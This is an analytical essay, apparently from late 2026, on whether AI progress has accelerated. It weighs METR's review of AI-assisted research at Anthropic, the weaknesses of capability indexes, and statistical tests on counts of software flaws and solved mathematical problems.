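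To find the cause, METR examined data on training methods, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI agents, and held about 15 interviews. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

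Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe them in general terms. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

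Anthropic broadly accepted METR's findings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as writing that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The company had been more cautious in August, when it said in its public risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic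 risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Whether the factor is just above or just below two may matter for that threshold, but the difference is tiny compared with METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. The public ECI data are consistent with slow progress in 2023, when GPT-4 held the record for almost a year.

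### Objections to the scale

An analyst who says that progress has doubled in speed must assume that a ten-point gain means the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. METR's time horizons show how much the choice of unit matters. The horizon rose from 114 minutes for Claude Opus 4.1 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That increase was larger in minutes than the entire rise from GPT-2 to Opus 4.1, but it was 1.3 doublings, compared with more than 11 for the earlier rise. The same data can show explosive acceleration or fairly steady growth, and METR's tasks can't determine which unit is right for measuring ability in general.

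The ECI has a less obvious version of this problem. Because of the shape of the function σ, its formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%. A different S-shaped function could fit the scores about as well and rank the models in nearly the same order, but with different distances between them.

Claims about which model is ahead are therefore safer than claims about how fast models are improving. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 on the ECI, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then the best non-reasoning model, scored 135.2. Stretching or squeezing the scale would change the size of that gap but not which model was ahead. The jump with reasoning models is better established than the claim that progress afterwards was twice as fast.

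The indexes also cover some abilities better than others. Ho and colleagues say that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and Epoch AI says that its three accelerating metrics are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and companies have deliberately worked on them. Progress may have accelerated less in work that is harder to check. METR's conclusion about Anthropic is similarly limited to well-specified tasks.

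A single score can also hide differences between companies. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on one that uses images. Adding programming benchmarks to an index would therefore raise Claude's scores relative to its rivals'. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, although the questions are the same.

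This means an index can accelerate even when every ability is improving at a steady rate. Suppose models gain 8 points a year in general knowledge and 16 in reasoning, both at constant rates. If most benchmarks test knowledge before 2024 and reasoning after it, the index will climb by about 8 points a year and then by about 16. Many of the benchmarks released since 2024 do test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Their makers had good reason to choose these subjects, because older tests could no longer distinguish the best models.

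Time horizons might contain a similar distortion, since METR combined very short tasks with much longer ones. Suppose each doubling in length makes a short task one unit harder, but a long task only half a unit harder because much of the extra time goes on routine steps. If models improved by two units a year, their time horizon would double twice a year among the short tasks and four times a year among the long ones. If both the ECI and time horizons were distorted this way, their agreement would be weaker evidence of a real acceleration.

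The timing counts against this explanation for time horizons, at least in its simplest form. The short tasks end at 30 seconds, and GPT-4 had passed that point by March 2023, about a year and a half before the October 2024 break that Epoch AI found in METR's data. The explanation is harder to dismiss for the ECI. WeirdML, a single benchmark throughout, showed no acceleration, as one would expect if a changing mix of benchmarks had produced the ECI's break. But that result also fits Epoch AI's explanation that companies had not trained for conditions like WeirdML's.

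### From a steeper slope to the rate of breakthroughs

Even on a perfect scale, the available scores would cover too little time to answer the question about seventy years. The longest ECI analysis begins in December 2021 and covers four years, or about 6% of the period since 1956. It can't show whether the change in 2024 was unusual, because nobody has comparable scores for the years around 1980 or 2012. There may have been several such changes before, followed by slowdowns.

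When Epoch AI fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models, the arrival of reasoning models accounts for the whole change of slope. When o1 came out in December 2024, it was about 8 points above the line for other models, or 1.3 years of progress at their pace. That is too small to count as a substantial jump by the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts used. But the reasoning line was also steeper, and by June 2026 it was about 18 points above where the older line would have been, a lead of nearly three years.

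Progress can keep speeding up even if breakthroughs come no more often. Suppose that an index rises by 6 points a year and that a breakthrough every five years permanently adds 8 points a year to its slope. After ten years and two breakthroughs, the index rises by 22 points a year, almost four times as fast as at the start.

A field may also need new breakthroughs just to keep its index on a straight line, if each method yields less over time. The ECI's steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024 could come from one breakthrough that companies have continued to exploit, or from several that each arrived as gains from the previous one ran out. The ECI alone isn't enough to tell which.

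If METR is right about Anthropic, the faster pace there comes mainly from AI assistance with many kinds of research, not from one new method. That could make breakthroughs more frequent, because the company would try more ideas in the same time. But the AECI would also climb faster if AI mainly helped staff make small improvements more quickly. Telling these cases apart would require a record of which advances produced the gains, and the internal data that might contain one are mostly redacted.

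## Counting solutions to problems listed in advance

Mathematicians have kept lists of open problems for over a century, so a count of solutions can reach much further back than any capability index, which uses tests with known answers. Fixing the list in advance also avoids much of the problem of hindsight, and problems that no program has solved stay on the list.

Such a count measures discoveries made with AI, not advances in AI itself. A proof of a famous conjecture is an advance in mathematics. It shows that some AI system has become good enough to find it, but one system can find hundreds of proofs, so the number of proofs is a poor guide to the number of AI advances behind them. The count can also miss advances in AI, such as AlphaGo, which solved no open problem and so would not have been included.

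### METR's study of discoveries

In August 2026 METR looked for changes of slope in three kinds of discovery: flaws in software, solutions in mathematics, and improvements to algorithms. It chose January 2026 as the date when AI might start to have a visible effect, and it counted every discovery, whether or not AI had helped. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warned that some mistakes probably remained.

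Software flaws showed the clearest acceleration. The table extends each 2026 count to a full year to compare it with 2025.

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
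| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

Nobody had listed these flaws in advance, so the counts depend on how hard people looked. Anthropic alone had promised up to $100 million of free use of one of its models to find and fix them. The number of serious flaws may also have grown less than the total. Reported flaws rose 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but flaws that attackers had exploited rose only 10%. Attackers can take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the 10% figure may still rise.

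METR found no clear acceleration in its seven data series on algorithms. The chess program Stockfish had gained about 50 Elo points a year on fixed hardware since 2013, and the gains showed no sign of speeding up. Gurobi, which solves planning problems, became 13% faster with its 2022 release and 0.6% faster with its 2025 release.

Two of the seven series measure advances in AI itself. People compete to train a small language model (nanoGPT) or an image classifier (CIFAR-10) to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. AI systems had contributed five improvements to the nanoGPT record, a fairly small share of the progress. An AI system also held the CIFAR-10 record. It had cut the previous time by 23%, which was not unusually large for that contest. In public results, AI had sped up discoveries in software security and probably in mathematics, but not in AI research, though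 companies may keep their best training methods secret.

### The weak case from older lists

The evidence from mathematics was much thinner than the evidence from software. None of David Hilbert's 23 problems from 1900 had been fully solved since 1998. The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, had 17 solutions, 13 of them found by 2010 and none from AI. Five of Stephen Smale's 18 problems from 1998 had been solved. One of those five solutions, which AI helped to find in 2026, was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions.

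Paul Erdős left many more problems, but their solutions are hard to date. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" on Thomas Bloom's website in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of these problems years earlier. METR instead dated solutions by the years of the papers Bloom cites. It found a rise in 2024, which it could not explain, and another in 2026, when many solutions came from AI. Bloom also kept adding problems, so the list was not fixed.

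The mathematician Ben Green has circulated a list of 100 open problems since 2018. METR counted 13 solutions from 2019 to 2025, or 1.86 a year. Three more came in about the first seven and a half months of 2026. At the old rate, the expected number for that period is 1.16, and the probability of three or more is

1 − e^(−1.16) × (1 + 1.16 + 1.16²/2) ≈ 11%

This calculation treats the old rate as known exactly, although it is estimated from 13 solutions. The two-period binomial test also allows for chance in the earlier count, and gives 14%. One of the three solutions settled only half of its problem. Without it, the probability of at least two is 32%. The Bayes factor for a tripled rate is about 2.6, similar to the evidence from a single large advance.

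METR credited AI with only two of the three solutions, so AI's share is smaller still. METR called the evidence from its older lists weak, and the calculation supports that. But even if the rate of solutions had tripled, the average number in that time would be only 3.5, so the list could hardly have given a strong result so soon.

### What changed in the autumn

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem* explains that this is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which has carried a $1 million prize since 2000. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every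 step. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* quotes a joint statement in which Lean's developers and the Mathlib Initiative said they had full confidence in the proof.

Before September, mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem, the Poincaré conjecture, in about 26 years. Adding up the years that each problem stayed open gives one solution in roughly 160 problem-years, or 0.6% per problem per year. Even if the rate were 1%, the chance that two or more of the remaining six would be solved in a given year is about 0.17%.

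That figure assumes the two solutions were independent, but they weren't entirely. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it applied its model to the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one.

The Riemann hypothesis has a further advantage as evidence. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's argument that people had named it in advance, over three decades, as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Sceptics could say of earlier solutions that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it, but they could not say that of this one. Yudkowsky added that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. If that was their median, and a proof was equally likely to come at any time, they gave it a chance of about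 0.15% in any given week. However, the forecasters could not know about the work inside Anthropic, which had been going on for about six weeks.

OpenAI's release of 6 October was far larger, with 722 papers on 372 groups of related problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9% of them. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases in another 27%. It therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted.

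OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal at the frontier of mathematics.

### The end of a flat series

The October release also overturned one of METR's findings within two months. Multiplying two large n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω arithmetic steps, and METR had included the best proven value of ω among its flat series. That value fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but six improvements after 2010 lowered it only from 2.3737 to 2.3713 in 2024. OpenAI lowered it to 2.25.

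Since 2010 the record had fallen by about 0.00017 a year. Using AI Impacts' formula for a discontinuity, the jump equals

(2.3713 − 2.25) / 0.00017 − 2 ≈ 700 years

of earlier progress. If the trend starts in 1969, the yearly fall is 0.0079 and the jump equals 13 years. The choice of starting point changes the size of the jump more than fiftyfold, but it passes the ten-year threshold either way, which neither AlexNet nor AlphaGo did.

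On 24 November OpenAI proved that no exact method can have an exponent below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the proof, which is partly machine-checked. The October result had already shown that algorithms can have exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4, as Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. Together the two results settle the exponent, so the series cannot fall any further and will look flat from now on, however fast AI improves.

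Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing in modern AI, so a faster method discovered by AI could in principle also advance AI. The new method has not done so yet. Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that nobody has found a case where it is faster in practice. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although he wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would surely find some.

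### Binder's count of famous problems

Damon Binder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2 December 2026) provides a longer and more uniform record. Binder ranked open problems by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts of papers in zbMATH Open, the main index of mathematical literature. He then counted how many of the top problems people or AI solved in each year since 1975.

In the six months before publication, 32 of the top 100 problems were solved, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four, in 1984 and again in 2008.

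| Rank of problem | Solved 1975–2025 | Yearly rate per problem, 1975–2025 | Solved since May 2026 | Share of the group solved since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 50% |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 20% |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 33% |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 32% |

Binder estimates that problems were being solved 39 to 96 times as fast as before, depending on the group. Almost a third of the top 300 were solved in half a year, which would have taken more than 25 years at the old pace.

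A conservative Poisson test assumes that the old record of four solutions a year was the normal rate. At that rate, six months would bring two solutions on average, and the probability of 32 or more would be about 2 × 10^(−27).

Binder chose the window after seeing the burst, which makes this figure too small. But even multiplying it by a thousand, to allow for a thousand equally good windows, gives a probability of about 2 × 10^(−24). The result would also hold if most of the solutions were discounted because their proofs turned out to be wrong or the problems had been ranked too highly.

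| Solutions that remain | Probability of at least this many at the record pace |
|---|---|
| 32 | 2 × 10^(−27) |
| 16 | 5 × 10^(−10) |
| 8 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 5% |

An analyst would have to throw out 27 of the 32 before the rest looked ordinary.

### Whether clustering could explain it

The Poisson formula assumes that solutions are independent, and these plainly were not. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a single model that OpenAI began training on 28 August had solved Navier–Stokes and more than 100 other open problems by 21 September. Some of the proofs also depend on others. OpenAI showed that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, and Leech and colleagues point out that this proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Four more papers cite the release's partial result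 on the Riemann hypothesis.

To explain the burst without a change in the rate, solutions would have to be heavily clustered. Suppose that solutions to the top 100 problems always came in groups of 32, with one group every eight years on average. The long-run rate would still be four a year, and the chance of a group in any six months would be 6%, so the burst would not be very surprising. But no year between 1975 and 2025 had more than four solutions, and the chance of seeing no group in that whole period would be about 0.2%. With groups of 16 every four years on average, that chance would be about three in a million.

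Bursts of this size were therefore too rare under the old process to explain 2026. The rate at which people and machines together solve famous problems changed, even if a single AI model produced most of the solutions.

### Attempts, spending and failures

More solutions could come from more attempts or from a better chance of success per attempt. Attempts have certainly increased. Until recently, only a few specialists worked on a given problem in any year, but one company has now tried about 4,000 problems with one model.

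Low computing costs make it possible to try thousands of problems. Binder estimates that computing cost an average of about $110 per solution for nine problems with usable data, excluding outliers and the cost of training the model. If failed attempts cost the same, trying all 4,000 problems would have cost about $440,000, or roughly $1,200 for each of the 372 groups with some progress. Binder roughly estimates that one solution would require at least four and a half months of full-time human research.

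Spending on the most famous problems was much higher. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes. Binder puts the computing cost at $2.7 million, while Kristjan Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, estimates at least $10 million. Binder suggests that extra effort on famous problems may be one reason half of the top ten have been solved, compared with about a third of the rest. The difference could also be luck. If every problem in the top 300 had the same 32% chance of being solved, at least five of the top ten would be solved about 18% of the time.

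Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website where anyone can set an AI agent to work on open problems. The site opened on 26 November and had reported 2,616 solutions by the following Monday. Many were to minor questions about sequences of whole numbers, and some agents proved statements that had been mistranslated into Lean. A count of solutions can therefore rise by thousands in a weekend if it has no threshold for importance.

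More attempts alone can't explain the rise in solutions to famous problems, because earlier models would have failed however often people ran them. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that, as far as he knew, language models had not made a single new discovery. That October OpenAI announced that AI had solved ten Erdős problems, but mathematicians had already published the solutions. The chance that an attempt succeeds must have risen a great deal since then, but nobody can say how much of the increase in solutions came from better models and how much from more attempts.

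Counts of solved problems can leave out failures. When OpenAI announced ten solutions on 1 August, Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* covered the same announcement, and its author guessed in a comment that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues give a success rate of 45% for an earlier OpenAI announcement, compared with 9% in October. These percentages don't show whether the models were getting better or worse, because OpenAI chose different problems each time.

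For October, at least the total number of attempts is public. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not said which problems its model failed to solve, so outsiders can't check whether they were harder or more important than the ones it solved. OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. The company says nearly all the papers came from a single agent answering a single prompt, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland as saying that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can repeat it with the model. This uncertainty affects estimates of the effort involved, but not the validity of the proofs.

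Binder's count is much less exposed to this problem. If a company tries a listed problem and fails, the problem stays open and counts against AI whether or not anyone hears about the attempt. Epoch AI built a smaller list for the same purpose, and its *FrontierMath* explains that isolated solutions to Erdős problems were hard to interpret because nobody knew how important the problems were or how hard people had tried to solve them. The list sorts its problems by how important mathematicians consider them. By August AI had solved three of the 50, mostly less interesting ones, a much more modest record than that summer's announcements suggested.

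### Rankings made after the fact

A list of problems can change if its ranking is updated. When someone solves a famous problem, other mathematicians write papers about the solution, and those papers mention the problem. If the ranking counts those papers, solved problems will move up, and the top 100 will contain more of them than it would have if it had been ranked before the burst.

Binder's results show little sign of this. A late ranking should push solved problems toward the top, so the solved share should fall steadily with rank. It is 50% for the top ten, but ten problems are too few to prove much. The next three groups show no steady fall, at 20%, 33% and 32%. As in the robustness calculation, even if half of the 32 solved problems owed their places to recent publicity, 16 solutions in six months would still far exceed the historical record. Freezing the ranking at the end of 2025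 would remove the doubt.

The worry is more serious for another widely quoted figure, that the October release included solutions to 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems using language models' pairwise comparisons of their importance. The current edition is dated 6 October, the same day as OpenAI's release. ProofAtlas keeps the original ranks of problems from earlier editions, so someone could repeat the count with a list from before the release. Until someone does, the 90 is weaker evidence than Binder's 32. It also has no historical baseline like Binder's 51 years of earlier solutions.

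Mathematicians also wondered whether AI was only good at certain kinds of problem, especially those that a counterexample could settle. If so, the burst would end when those problems ran out. Binder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's solutions in the top 300, compared with a quarter of people's solutions from the previous decade. Leech and colleagues similarly counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%.

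### How many AI advances lie behind the solutions

The solutions of 2026 came from only a few systems, all from OpenAI and Anthropic in the best-known cases.

| Date in 2026 | Main result | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Internal OpenAI model |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Claude Fable |
| 1 August | Ten open problems | Internal version of OpenAI's Astra |
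| September and October | Navier–Stokes and the 372 groups | OpenAI model in training since 28 August |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Internal Claude model |
| 24 November | Lower bound for matrix multiplication | Unnamed internal OpenAI model |

Hundreds of proofs can be weak or overwhelming evidence that AI breakthroughs have become more frequent, depending on how an analyst groups a handful of models. Each row of the table could count as a separate breakthrough, or the whole table could count as one that two companies reached at about the same time and have been improving since. At a rate of one breakthrough every five years, six months should bring 0.1 on average, with a 9.5% chance of at least one and a 0.5% chance of at least two. Counting one breakthrough gives a Bayes factor of 2.5 in favour of a tripled rate, counting two gives 7.4, and counting six gives about 600.

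The jump from ten solutions at the start of August to more than 100 by late September is a reason to count at least two breakthroughs. OpenAI wrote that the pace had surprised its mathematicians. But OpenAI had also greatly expanded its search by then, and it has not published what it changed in the newer model's training. It might have found a new method or used more computing power with the old one. One company's models also build on each other, so these are no more independent than AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero.

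There may even have been no new breakthrough in 2026. Suppose that the difficulty of 100 famous problems follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that models keep improving by 14 points a year, as reasoning models have since 2024. As the models pass through the middle of the curve, they would solve about 4, 15, 31, 31, 15 and 4 problems in successive half-years. The third figure is close to the real 32, even though the models in this example improve at a constant rate.

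In this example, 15 problems are solved in the half-year before the burst. If a sudden advance in AI had caused the burst, the number solved in those months would have been close to usual. The best-known solutions date from May at the earliest, which fits a sudden advance somewhat better, but Binder's table omits January to April 2026, the months that would best distinguish the two explanations.
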